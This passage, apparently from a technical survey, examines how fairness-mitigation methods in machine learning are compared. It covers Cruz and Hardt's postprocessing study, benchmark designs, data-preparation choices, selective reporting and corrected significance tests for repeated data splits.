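The benchmark and its re-run left out postprocessing, which is the center of Cruz and Hardt's study. Many papers had reported improvements on Hardt's original method, but Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors made postprocessing look weaker than it is. They designed their comparison to avoid both.

First they needed a way to set postprocessing to a chosen degree of fairness. A classifier satisfies r-relaxed equalized odds if, for every pair of groups a and b,

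max over y ∈ {0, 1} of ( P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) ) ≤ r

The constraint allows true positive rates and false positive rates to each differ between groups by at most r. Setting r = 0 gives ordinary equalized odds, and every classifier satisfies the constraint at r = 1. A classifier's equalized odds gap is the smallest r for which it satisfies the constraint.

For each group, the possible thresholds trace a curve of false positive and true positive rates, called the ROC curve. Choosing randomly between thresholds also makes the points between them available. Strict equality forces all groups to the same point, which usually means that all but one do worse than their scores would allow. With r above zero, each group can have its own point, as long as no two groups are more than r apart in either rate. The best choice minimizes

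error rate = P(Y = 0) × FPR + P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR)

where FPR and TPR are the overall false positive and true positive rates. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software usually solves here in a few seconds.

### Unprocessing step by step

A model trained to be fair and a model trained to be accurate are hard to compare, because the first has the smaller gap and the second makes fewer errors. Cruz and Hardt solve this by removing the fairness constraint from the first model, a step they call unprocessing. The table shows two invented models tested on the 200 loan applicants from the earlier example. Group a has 50 people who would repay and 50 who would default, and group b has 30 who would repay and 70 who would default.

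| Model | Group | Threshold | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | a | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Fair | a | 0.7 | 35 | 6 | 79 |
| Fair | b | 0.5 | 24 | 14 | 80 |
| Fair | b | 0.7 | 18 | 7 | 81 |
| Ordinary | a | 0.5 | 40 | 8 | 82 |
| Ordinary | a | 0.6 | 35 | 5 | 80 |
| Ordinary | b | 0.4 | 21 | 7 | 84 |
| Ordinary | b | 0.5 | 17 | 2 | 85 |

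1. Start with the models as trained, with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. The fair model has an accuracy of 80% and an equalized odds gap of zero. The ordinary model has an accuracy of 83.5% and a gap of 0.23. Neither is better on both counts.
2. Unprocess the fair model by keeping its scores and giving each group the threshold with the most correct decisions. That is 0.5 for group a and 0.7 for group b. Accuracy rises to 80.5% and the gap to 0.20.
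3. Do the same for the ordinary model. Its best thresholds are already 0.5 in both groups, so nothing changes.
4. Compare the two unconstrained models. The ordinary model is more accurate by 3 points, so it has the better scores.
5. Postprocess the ordinary model to the gap of the original fair model. Thresholds of 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b give both groups a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The gap is zero and accuracy is 82%, which is 2 points higher than the fair model's.

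Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model if its scores are calibrated within each group, which means that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 do repay. The best threshold is then the same for every group:

t = cost of a wrong approval / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal)

With equal costs, t is 0.5. A fairness constraint during training shifts the groups' scores relative to each other, and unprocessing reverses this shift.

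### The two errors

Cruz and Hardt describe the error of comparing methods that use different base models. Suppose researchers postprocess scores as weak as those of the fair model in the table and get an accuracy of 80% with no gap. Their new method uses a better learning algorithm and gets 81%. The new method appears more accurate, but postprocessing the ordinary model's scores would have given 82%.

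The other error is to compare methods at different degrees of constraint. Popular software offered postprocessing only with exact equality, while most other methods leave a small gap. Suppose a new method has an accuracy of 82.2% with a gap of 0.05, and strict postprocessing gets 82%. The new method seems better only because it is allowed a larger gap. If the lender used the ordinary model's unconstrained pair of thresholds for a random 21% or so of applicants and the strict pair for the rest, the gap would also be 0.05 and accuracy would be 82.3%.

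In an earlier comparison, *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020) tested 28 combinations of methods and models. They paired each of two preprocessing methods with the same seven base models, so readers can separate the effect of the method from that of the model. To avoid picking one degree of constraint, they averaged performance and fairness over all thresholds and all values of the control parameter. Their score, fair efficiency, is the harmonic mean of average performance (P) and average fairness (F), 2PF/(P + F).

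This average includes thresholds that no lender would use, such as one near zero, which approves everyone and so counts as perfectly fair. Jones and colleagues also left out postprocessing, so their study can't answer the question Cruz and Hardt asked.

### The experiment of Cruz and Hardt

Cruz and Hardt combined four base models with five mitigation methods. The base models were gradient boosting, random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and logistic regression. Two of the mitigation methods are preprocessing methods: learned fair representations (LFR), which re-encodes the data to hide group membership, and the correlation remover, which removes the linear relation between the group and the other columns. The other three are in-processing methods: exponentiated gradient, a simpler grid-based version of it, and FairGBM, which builds a fairness constraint into gradient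 boosting. This made 20 pairings, including the four models without mitigation.

Training each pairing with 50 random settings gave 1,000 models in each of 11 scenarios. Five scenarios used large census tasks with four racial groups, five used the same tasks with only the two largest groups, and one used the MEPS medical survey.

In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They postprocessed this model for every value of r in steps of 0.01 and compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data. In all 11 scenarios, the curve matched or beat every other model at every degree of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

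The comparison slightly favored the competing models. Cruz and Hardt chose the postprocessed model before looking at the test data, but they plotted the test result of every competing model, so one of those could have landed above the curve by chance.

In another respect, postprocessing had the advantage, because it could start from the best of 1,000 models, while each rival pairing had 50. On ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, a task about health insurance, the best model was an ordinary gradient boosting model, so 50 tries would have been enough. On the other three census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from gradient boosting combined with a mitigation method, with the correlation remover on two tasks and the grid-based method on one. Training only ordinary models would have given postprocessing slightly less accurate scores to start from on those three tasks. Mitigation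 during training can therefore still be useful, but in these cases it helped by producing more accurate scores.

Among the rival methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs. The preprocessing methods did poorly, and LFR lost a lot of accuracy when it reached small gaps. After unprocessing, models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM on ACSIncome had about the same accuracy and gaps as ordinary models, which suggests that their constraints had worked much like changing the thresholds.

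### Where the result may not hold

All the data were tabular. Hardt, Price and Srebro had proved that postprocessing is close to optimal when a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions. On images or text, the scores may be further from the true probabilities, so the argument for postprocessing may be weaker.

Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that Woodworth and co-workers had constructed counterexamples. A simple case shows how postprocessing can fail. Suppose half of all applicants repay, group membership predicts repayment correctly 90% of the time, and a credit record does so 80% of the time, independently of the group. The most accurate yes-or-no rule follows the group alone. Everyone in a group then gets the same output, so postprocessing can equalize error rates only by deciding at random. A rule based on the credit record would satisfy equalized odds with an accuracy of 80%.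 If the model outputs probabilities instead, people with good and bad records get different scores within each group, and a separate threshold for each group recovers the credit-record rule. That may be why no counterexample appeared among the 11,000 models.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove a more general result for the true probabilities of repayment. If decisions may depend on the group, every rule on the Pareto front consists of one threshold per group, whatever technique produced it. The theorem covers fairness measures that compare one average per group, such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. It does not cover equalized odds, which compares two rates at once. For some measures, the best rule can approve the people below a threshold and refuse those above it.

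Separate thresholds require a lender to use an applicant's group, which the law may forbid. Cruz and Hardt's finding is then of little practical help, and a method such as exponentiated gradient may be the only option. But this legal distinction may not match how models behave. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which an in-processing method without access to the group still ended up with different thresholds for different groups, which can happen when other columns reveal the group.

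Each scenario used a single split, with 60% of the rows for training on the census tasks and about 48% on MEPS. The confidence intervals come from resampling the evaluation rows, so they omit variation from the choice of training rows and from training itself. This omission probably matters little on the census tasks, which have 0.6 to 2.3 million rows. MEPS has only 49,075 rows and had the widest intervals, so a rival method could have matched the curve there without being equally good. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because of flaws in those datasets, so the result is untested on two of the most popular datasets in the field.

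### Tree-based models as baselines

In all five census tasks, the most accurate model was based on gradient boosting. Many papers on fair learning compare only neural networks, although tree-based models usually do better on tabular data. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) examined how this omission affects the comparison by testing 17 types of model on eight datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations. The models included exponentiated gradient, Hardt's postprocessing and LFR, all using gradient boosting, as well as distributionally robust methods, which train a neural network to do well on the worst-off part of the data.

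The main measures were overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy among four groups), and the difference in accuracy between groups. Ordinary tree-based models matched or beat the specialized methods on all eight datasets. A specialized method had the highest worst-group accuracy on only two, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Tree-based models also depended less on tuning. Gardner and colleagues dropped the settings that did badly on every dataset, ranked the rest, and found that performance fell more slowly from the best setting downward for tree-based models. These models also ran much faster. About 12,000 XGBoost runs on ACSIncome took one day on a single processor, or 7 seconds each, while 3,250 runs of one robust method took 58 days on a graphics processor, or 26 minutes each.

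These results show that trees are a strong baseline for accuracy within groups, but such accuracy does not guarantee small fairness gaps. In the first loan example, accuracy was 80% in one group and 81% in the other, while the equalized odds gap was 0.20. Cruz and Hardt's most accurate model on ACSIncome, a gradient boosting model, had a gap of 0.38 among four racial groups. Jones and colleagues likewise found that ordinary models, including XGBoost, were typically not fair enough as measured by equal opportunity and disparate impact.

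The robust methods all used neural networks, because their training procedures don't work with trees. Gardner and colleagues say they can't tell whether the advantage comes from the trees or from how they are trained. So, at least for the robust methods, the study has the unequal base models that Cruz and Hardt set out to remove.

### Newer comparisons

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) partly supports the case for postprocessing. It tested mitigation methods on synthetic tabular data generated with a privacy guarantee for the people in the original data. Postprocessing gave the best fairness at a given level of performance, and did so more reliably than the other two kinds of method. Among postprocessing methods, reject option classification, which changes decisions only for people whose scores are near the threshold, was the most consistent. Calibrated equalized odds, which tries to keep scores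 calibrated while narrowing a gap in error rates, was the most variable. The study used uniform configurations, so tuning might have changed this difference in consistency.

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* reports that calibrated equalized odds and a threshold-based method were not always robust across datasets. This suggests that users can't expect Cruz and Hardt's result from every postprocessing tool and base model. It doesn't directly contradict that result, because Cruz and Hardt postprocessed the most accurate of 1,000 models and could vary how strictly they enforced the fairness constraint.

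*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) proposed a preprocessing method but found that two in-processing methods, including exponentiated gradient, tended to have better trade-off curves. Cruz and Hardt also observed that in-processing did better than preprocessing. The 2026 result is more credible than most such results because the researchers had no reason to favor methods that competed with their own.

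*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) may challenge Cruz and Hardt's result. It estimates the best accuracy that any classifier could reach at a given level of fairness, and both FairGBM and group-specific thresholds fell well short of that estimate. Both findings can be true, because Cruz and Hardt showed only that postprocessing beats the methods they tested. By the theorem of Wilms and Heitz, perfect scores with the right thresholds would leave no room for improvement on the measures it covers, so a real shortfall on those measures would point to imperfect scores or poorly chosen thresholds. The estimate could also be too optimistic.

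For images, the best evidence is the study by Tan and colleagues, who tuned each method separately on each dataset and averaged five runs. Many mitigation methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model, and none was best everywhere. Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images and was not designed for fairness. On all seven datasets, it increased accuracy for the classification tasks or the corresponding performance score for the medical ones. It helped both groups but usually helped the better-served group more, so the performance gap between them grew on five of the seven datasets.

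The ranking also depends on the measure. A penalty from the same family as DiffDP improved the equalized odds score on six of the seven datasets and reduced overall performance on six. Tan and colleagues chose its settings based on the groups' accuracy, so the study doesn't show how well the penalty would do if tuned for equalized odds.

### Identical settings or equal budgets

Han and colleagues gave every method identical settings, whereas Cruz and Hardt tried the same number of settings for every pairing of method and underlying model. The advantage of identical settings is that only the method changes between two rows of a table. They also require little compute, cause no selection error, and prevent researchers from favoring their own method by searching longer.

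Identical settings can favor one method over another. A batch of 32 rows is fine for DiffDP but too small for HSIC, which needs many pairs. Tan and colleagues found that one optimizer worked better on a dataset of celebrity faces and another on a dataset of skin images, so using the same one for both can distort comparisons on one of them. Han and colleagues had to choose separate control parameter ranges for DiffDP and HSIC, because a value of 1 is moderate for DiffDP but has almost no effect with HSIC.

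Under an equal budget, each method gets the same number of tries, and researchers choose its settings on validation data by the same rule. The result is closer to what a user wants to know, but it holds only for budgets of about that size. Suppose method X is fairer when well tuned, but only 10% of its settings work well, compared with 50% for method Y. With five tries, the chance of finding a good setting is 41% for X and 97% for Y, so Y would probably rank first. With 50 tries, the chance is above 99% for both, so X would probably rank first.

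As with exponentiated gradient, methods given the same number of tries can use different amounts of computing time. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, one training run on ACSIncome took 7 minutes 10 seconds with DiffDP and 9 minutes 50 seconds with HSIC, so DiffDP would get about 37% more tries in the same computing time.

An equal tuning budget is the more convincing design for showing that one method is better than another, provided the researchers retrain each method at its chosen settings with new seeds and report the average. Otherwise the method whose results vary most may win, as can happen on a Pareto front. Everything outside the method should still be the same, including the rows, the splits, the fairness measure and, where possible, the base model. Sensitivity to tuning is worth reporting separately, as Gardner and colleagues did, because a user who can do only five tuning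 runs may be better off with the method that is second best after fifty.

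## Differences in data preparation and problem set-up between papers

Two experiments can use the same named dataset, method and seed and still differ, because researchers prepare the data and set up the problem differently. The seed determines which rows of the prepared table go into each split, so the same seed splits Adult differently depending on whether researchers keep or drop incomplete rows. Researchers also choose how to define the groups and what the classifier predicts, and many papers don't report these choices.

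Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers. Of these uses, 262 involved a prediction task. For 98 of those 262, they could not work out which columns the model had used, and for another 34 they had to guess. They found code for only 39% of the 280 uses.

### Dataset versions and missing values

Bank Marketing, a record of a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls, has four official versions. Papers in the survey used two of them, one with more columns and slightly fewer rows than the other. The name ACSIncome is even more ambiguous. Ding and colleagues released the dataset for fifty states and Puerto Rico in each of five years, so the name can refer to any of 255 datasets or to data for the whole country. They found that the effect of a mitigation method varied greatly by state.

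Researchers also handle missing values differently. Friedler and colleagues dropped 2,399 incomplete rows from Adult's training file, about 7% of it, while others fill in the missing values. Suppose 100 women in a test set would repay a loan, and 20 of them have no recorded income. A classifier approves 72 of the 80 with complete records but only 8 of the other 20. Its true positive rate for women is 80% with all rows included and 90% without the incomplete ones. If the rate for men is 90% either way, a paper that keeps all the rows reports an equal opportunity gap of 10 points, and a paper that drops the incomplete ones reports no gap.

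*Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) found that filling in missing values gave a wider range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than deleting the rows that contained them. But filling them in also loses information, according to *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023), because whether a value is missing can itself help predict the outcome. Schelter and colleagues also report that the cleaning method can change how well a mitigation method works.

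### How many groups, and which ones

COMPAS records six racial categories. Of the 69 papers in the survey that used it, 59 gave enough information to show how they handled race, and those 59 handled it in eight different ways. Only one paper kept the data as they were, while 38 dropped some people and 20 merged categories. Of the 59 papers, 53 ended up with two racial groups.

Suppose a classifier approves 50% of white applicants, 30% of Black applicants and 60% of Asian applicants, and there are equal numbers of Black and Asian applicants. A paper that drops the Asian applicants reports a demographic parity gap of 20 points. If it merges them with the Black applicants, the combined approval rate is 45% and the gap is 5 points. If it keeps all three groups and reports the largest difference between any two, the gap is 30 points.

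The number of groups seems to matter less for training. Friedler and colleagues ran Feldman's method on ten splits, once with all groups and once with two. For most base models, accuracy and disparate impact hardly changed. Only the support vector machines were consistently more accurate with two groups.

Researchers also choose which attribute to protect. In nine papers that used the Bank Marketing dataset, the protected attribute was age, job or marital status, and age was split in three different ways. *FairRF*, for example, divides customers at 25. The papers also used two versions of the dataset, making seven different set-ups in total.

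Simson, Fabris and Kern trained 13 ordinary models under each set-up, averaged the results over ten splits, and ranked the models. Between set-ups, the average correlation was 0.75 for rankings by F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, and 0.04 for rankings by fairness gap. They call this gap an equalized odds difference, but their formula compares only true positive rates. The methods in Friedler's set also changed rank between set-ups.

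The correlation of 0.04 probably overstates the effect of preparation. Some set-ups protect different attributes, and a model that treats age groups alike won't necessarily treat married and single people alike. The F1 score ignores groups altogether, so rankings by F1 were bound to agree more. The highest and lowest gaps among the models also differed by only 0.10 on average, so sampling error could have reordered the models even under a single set-up. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable, as we would expect if sampling error played a part, because that measure uses every test row.

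On German Credit, 10 of 22 papers compared men and women despite the faulty sex code. Friedler and colleagues also compared people under 25 with everyone else, because an earlier analysis had found the most discrimination at that cutoff.

### Where the label is cut

Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult from census records that contain actual incomes, then varied the income threshold, usually $50,000, from $6,000 to $70,000. At each threshold they trained a gradient boosting model and applied three mitigation methods: LFR, exponentiated gradient and Hardt's postprocessing. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, which was close to the median income, than near $50,000. Testing a method only on the usual version of Adult therefore understates how much accuracy it would lose at a threshold closer to the median.

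In the Adult dataset, so few women earn more than $50,000 that ordinary logistic regression is more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%). Elsewhere, models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

*FETA* (2022), which proposes a training method for neural networks, sets the income threshold at $30,000 because Ding and colleagues had found the most severe unfairness near that value. Like the age threshold in German Credit, this gives a mitigation method a large gap to remove. The threshold is a useful stress test, but the improvement may be larger than a typical user would see.

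### Whether the model sees the group

Some papers give the model a person's race or sex as an input, and others remove it. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained models on ACSPublicCoverage with race, sex, both or neither as inputs, in combination with thousands of other choices. On its own, the choice of which to include explained at most about 0.5% of the variance in the equalized odds gap between racial groups. Removing race often changes little because other columns contain much of the same information.

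A small share of a large variance can still matter. If the gaps in such a study had a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.5% of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 20 × √0.005 ≈ 1.4 points, which is as large as some published gains.

### ABCFair

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, built a benchmark that varies the problem as well as the method. It has four dimensions:

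- the stage at which the method intervenes: the data, the training or the outputs
- the format of the groups: two groups, intersections such as Black women, or several attributes checked separately ("parallel")
- the fairness notion: equality between groups in the rate of positive decisions, true positive rate, false positive rate, precision, false omission rate (the share of refused people who deserved approval), accuracy or F1 score
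- the output: a yes-or-no decision or a score between 0 and 1

The ten methods comprise four for preprocessing, five for in-processing and one for postprocessing, which is Cruz and Hardt's. For each notion, the benchmark compares every group's rate with the overall rate:

violation = max over groups | rate in the group / overall rate − 1 |

In the first loan example, the approval rates were 50% and 25%, and the overall rate was 37.5%. The violation is therefore 0.33, while the demographic parity gap is 0.25.

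On ACSPublicCoverage, the choice of groups changed an ordinary neural network's demographic parity violation about tenfold, from 0.046 with two groups to 0.17 with parallel attributes and 0.48 with intersections. The table shows each method's best performance with the violation kept under a limit. Performance is accuracy for decisions and AUROC for scores. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

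| Method | Two groups, scores (limit 0.01) | Intersections, scores (limit 0.20) | Two groups, decisions (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping (preprocessing) | 81.2% | Limit not met | 78.7% |
| Fairret KLproj (training penalty) | 81.1% | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| Kamishima's penalty | 81.2% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| LAFTR | 65.4% | 68.8% | Limit not met |
| Cruz and Hardt's postprocessing | 69.5% | 68.0% | 78.8% |

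Label flipping, which changes some of the training labels, ties for first place with two groups but can't meet the limit for intersections. Postprocessing is among the worst methods for scores but among the best for decisions. Only postprocessing and exponentiated gradient meet a stricter limit of 0.01 on decisions, where postprocessing still reaches 78.8% and exponentiated gradient falls to 49.6%. Results also depend on the fairness notion. For equal opportunity between two groups, LAFTR comes within half a point of the best AUROC even at the strictest limit.

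Postprocessing has a poor AUROC because it outputs yes-or-no decisions, which discard the ranking of people within each class that AUROC measures. The fairness limit has little to do with it, since the AUROC stays at 69.6% even when the limit is looser than the ordinary model's own violation. A lender who needs scores has good reason to avoid the method, but the result doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt's finding about decisions. Defrance and colleagues also kept the training settings fixed, so tuning might change some of the other positions in the table.

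They also tested a less common choice, the source of the labels. In a dataset of 856 students, they trained models on people's predictions of school performance and tested them against both those predictions and the actual results. Fairer models were less accurate on the predictions but more accurate on the actual results. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the predictions did worse on the actual results. With so few students, this is at best suggestive, but the loss of accuracy usually seen in fairer models may come partly from testing on biased labels.

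### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists developed multiverse analysis after many of their field's findings had failed to replicate. A researcher lists the reasonable options for each decision, runs every combination, and reports the whole distribution of results. Simson and colleagues adapted it to fairness. Their nine decisions covered the inputs, the racial groups kept in training, the scaling of numbers, the binning of age and of income, the encoding of categories, the type of model, the way of splitting the data and the cutoff for a positive decision:

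4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 combinations

They trained a model for each one. The equalized odds gap ranged from 0 to 1, the widest range possible, and correlated only weakly with performance (0.15 for the F1 score). Stratification, which means keeping the proportions of some variable, such as race or the outcome, the same in the training and test sets, accounted for the largest share of the gap's variance (37.5%). The interaction between stratification and the cutoff accounted for 31.3%, and the cutoff alone for 8.1%.

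The large effect of stratification is surprising, and the random split may partly explain it. Each of the four options puts different people in the test set. If all models with the same option shared one split, the analysis would attribute chance differences between the splits to stratification. The team repeated everything with five seeds and found that stratification was important each time, but it would also appear important if a different option came out best with each seed.

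They then kept each model fixed and changed only its evaluation. They compared either white people with everyone else or all racial groups, kept or dropped small groups, and used either all the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles or US citizens only. These 28 evaluations (2 × 2 × 7) gave 1,720,320 gaps in total. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest gaps differed by at least 0.9. One model with typical variation had a gap of 0.64 under the standard evaluation and zero under another.

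Small groups probably explain much of this range. The data had nine racial groups, and the smallest made up 0.01% of the people. If a test subset contains only one person with the positive outcome from a group, that group's true positive rate is either 0 or 1, and the largest gap between groups can easily approach 1. The range is therefore a poor measure of how much fairness varies between, for example, Los Angeles and the rest of the data. But it shows that someone who picks the evaluation after seeing the results can report almost any number.

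### Selective reporting

Suppose a new method is exactly as fair as the baseline, and the measured difference between them varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher compares them using five seeds, three fairness measures and four versions of the data, which makes 60 possible results tables. If the results were independent, the most favorable table would show a gain of about 2.3 standard deviations, or 7 points. If the results had a correlation of 0.75 with each other, the gain would be about 3.5 points.

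Researchers can unintentionally prepare data in a way that favors a new method. When a result is disappointing, they look for mistakes. They may notice that a tiny group makes the fairness gap erratic, merge it with another group and run the experiment again. If the new method now beats the baselines, they stop looking. The change is easy to defend, but they wouldn't have made it if the first result had been good.

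Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, study cases where these choices are deliberate, such as when a company wants its model to look fair. The company can keep one fairness measure and change which attributes it analyses, or keep one attribute and search for a measure that gives the desired result. They demonstrated both on the MEPS medical survey, using 134 binary attributes and 12 measures. For race, 8 of the 12 measures indicated bias against Black people and 4 indicated bias against white people.

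The true positive rates of the two racial groups differed by 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, the interval widened to between −9.3 and 33.4, which includes zero. The demographic parity gap of 8.4 points remained significant. The correction protects against false alarms when someone tests many attributes, but a company could also add 133 irrelevant attributes to make a real gap look insignificant.

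Meding and Hagendorff therefore want researchers to choose and justify the attributes and measures before the analysis, report confidence intervals, and label anything added later as exploratory. In the longer run, they propose registering studies in advance. Registration should work well for new data but less well for Adult or COMPAS, because researchers already know from earlier papers which set-ups tend to produce large gaps.

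Simson and colleagues propose publishing the full distribution of results from a multiverse analysis. Changing only the evaluation takes little compute because it requires no retraining. But researchers still choose which options to include, and indefensible options can make a sound result look fragile. Simson and colleagues included dropping minority groups as an option because it appears in papers, but they strongly advise against it.

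### What standard preparation solves and hides

Shared benchmarks, including the Fair Fairness Benchmark, remove much of the freedom in data preparation by giving every method the same prepared data. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, one of the largest collections, with 44 datasets. Its software downloads the original files, fills in missing numbers with the median, encodes the categories and splits the data. If two papers use the same version and default settings, a difference between their results can't come from the rows or the encoding.

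The team tested seven mitigation methods and ordinary logistic regression on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five seeds each, or 5,440 models in total. Many of the methods' effects were no larger than 0.01, and no method was consistently best. Every method's results depended partly on how well the other columns predicted group membership. The results varied even though the team prepared the data the same way throughout, so standard preparation doesn't produce a stable ranking across datasets.

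A default also spreads one arbitrary choice to every paper that uses it. FairGround's two-group format merges all minority categories. If a method helps one minority but harms another, the harm can go undetected in every comparison that uses this format. Simson and colleagues describe their defaults as starting points that users can change. Checking some alternatives need not take much computation. In the multiverse study, a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, was enough to identify the most important decisions.

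## How to test whether one method is fairer than another

Suppose a researcher prepares the data the same way for two methods and tunes both with equal care, and the new method's fairness gap is still 3 points smaller than the baseline's. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. The right test depends on whether the researcher wants to compare two trained models, compare the procedures that train them, or learn how the methods would compare on new datasets.

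### Shared splits and paired differences

In this invented example, both methods run on the same five splits. The entries are fairness gaps in percentage points.

| | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 | Split 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 3.5 |
| New method | 9 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 3.1 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |

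A paper would report 10 ± 3.5 and 7 ± 3.1. These ranges overlap, so many readers would see no clear winner. Yet the new method had the smaller gap on every split. Both methods learned from the same people and were tested on the same people, so their gaps rose and fell together. Subtracting one from the other removes this shared variation:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

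The variance of the difference between two methods is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which here is 12.5 + 9.5 − 2 × 10.5 = 1. If each method had run on its own random splits, the covariance would have been zero and the standard deviation of the difference would have been 4.7 points instead of 1. Friedler and colleagues were therefore right to give every method the same ten splits. A researcher who copies another method's results from an older paper can't calculate paired differences.

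Checking whether error bars overlap is a poor test of significance, even for independent results. Two 95% confidence intervals of equal length overlap until the means are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.77 standard errors. Papers also use the ± sign for standard deviations, standard errors and confidence intervals, often without specifying which.

### Two finished models on one test set

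A researcher can compare two finished models by pairing their decisions on each person in the test set. Suppose the test set contains 40 women and 100 men with good credit. The baseline approves 30 of the women (75%) and 85 of the men (85%), a gap of 10 percentage points. The new model approves 34 women (85%) and 85 men, so its gap is zero. It approves six women whom the baseline refused and refuses two whom the baseline approved. Among the men, three change from refused to approved and three from approved to refused.

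Only the changed decisions affect the comparison. If b people in a group of n gain an approval and c people lose one, the variance of the change in the group's rate is about

(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n²

This gives 0.00475 for the women and 0.0006 for the men, so the standard error of the change in the gap is √0.00535, or 7.3 points. Treating the two models' results as independent would give a standard error of 10.2 points. Even with pairing, the 10-point improvement is only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

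McNemar's test, a standard way to compare the accuracy of two classifiers, uses the same kind of counts. Both calculations assume that the test set is a random sample of the people the lender will serve. They also treat the models as fixed, so they can't predict what would happen if the lender retrained either one.

### Why ten splits are not ten independent results

To compare procedures, researchers usually run both methods on J random splits and apply a paired t-test. It divides the mean difference by its estimated standard error, s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose ten 80/20 splits give a mean difference of 3 points and a standard deviation of 4:

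t = 3 / (4/√10) = 2.37

Ten splits give 9 degrees of freedom, so the threshold for the t statistic at the 5% significance level is 2.26. The new method seems to be fairer.

The test assumes that the ten differences are independent, but the splits come from the same dataset. On average, any two test sets share 20% of their people, and any two training sets share 80%. If the dataset happens to contain people who suit the new method, all ten results will tend to favor it.

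Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out how much this matters. Let v be the variance of the difference on one split and ρ the correlation between the differences on any two splits. The variance of the mean is then

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

Correlated results also lie closer together than independent ones would, so the observed variance s² averages only v(1 − ρ). The usual formula is therefore too small for two reasons. It leaves out the shared error, and it starts from a spread that is itself too small. Dividing the true variance of the mean by the average of s² gives the factor that should replace 1/J:

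1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

However, ρ is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that a model's performance on a person depends only on how many rows it learned from, not on which ones. The correlation then comes entirely from shared test rows and equals the fraction of the data used for testing, so ρ is 0.2 for an 80/20 split. The term ρ/(1 − ρ) is then the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows.

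### The corrected test

The corrected statistic is

t = mean difference / ( s × √(1/J + n_test/n_train) )

In the example, the square root is √(0.1 + 0.25) = 0.59, the standard error is 2.37 points, and t falls from 2.37 to 1.27. The threshold is still 2.26, so the 3-point difference is no longer significant. The mean difference would have to exceed 5.4 points to be significant. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the approximation, because the 3-point difference would be significant only if the true correlation were below about 1%.

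Running more splits makes the uncorrected test worse. The table keeps the mean difference at 3 points and the standard deviation at 4.

| Splits | Standard error, uncorrected | t, uncorrected | Standard error, corrected | t, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 points | 2.37 | 2.37 points | 1.27 |
| 30 | 0.73 points | 4.11 | 2.13 points | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.40 points | 7.50 | 2.04 points | 1.47 |
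| 1,000 | 0.13 points | 23.7 | 2.00 points | 1.50 |

As the researcher runs more splits, 1/J shrinks toward zero but n_test/n_train stays at 0.25, so the corrected standard error can't fall below 2 points. That remaining error comes from the limited number of people in the dataset. Fava's formula for the variance of a mean over splits leads to the same limit. With ten splits, a 3-point difference would be significant only if the dataset were about three times as large.

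If two methods are equally fair and the correlation is 0.2, the uncorrected test will find a significant difference about 26% of the time with ten splits and about 70% of the time with a hundred, instead of the intended 5%.

Nadeau and Bengio checked their correction on a letter recognition task. They drew 500 datasets of 300 examples each from a collection of 20,000 and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. The tests should have given false alarms 10% of the time. The uncorrected test gave far more, while the corrected one stayed close to or slightly above 10%. An older test based on five rounds of two-fold cross-validation also kept false alarms down but missed more real differences. Using more than 15 splits hardly improved the corrected test's ability to detect real differences. *Corrected test statistics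 for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples* describes correctR, a package for the statistics language R that covers random splits, k-fold cross-validation and repeated k-fold cross-validation.

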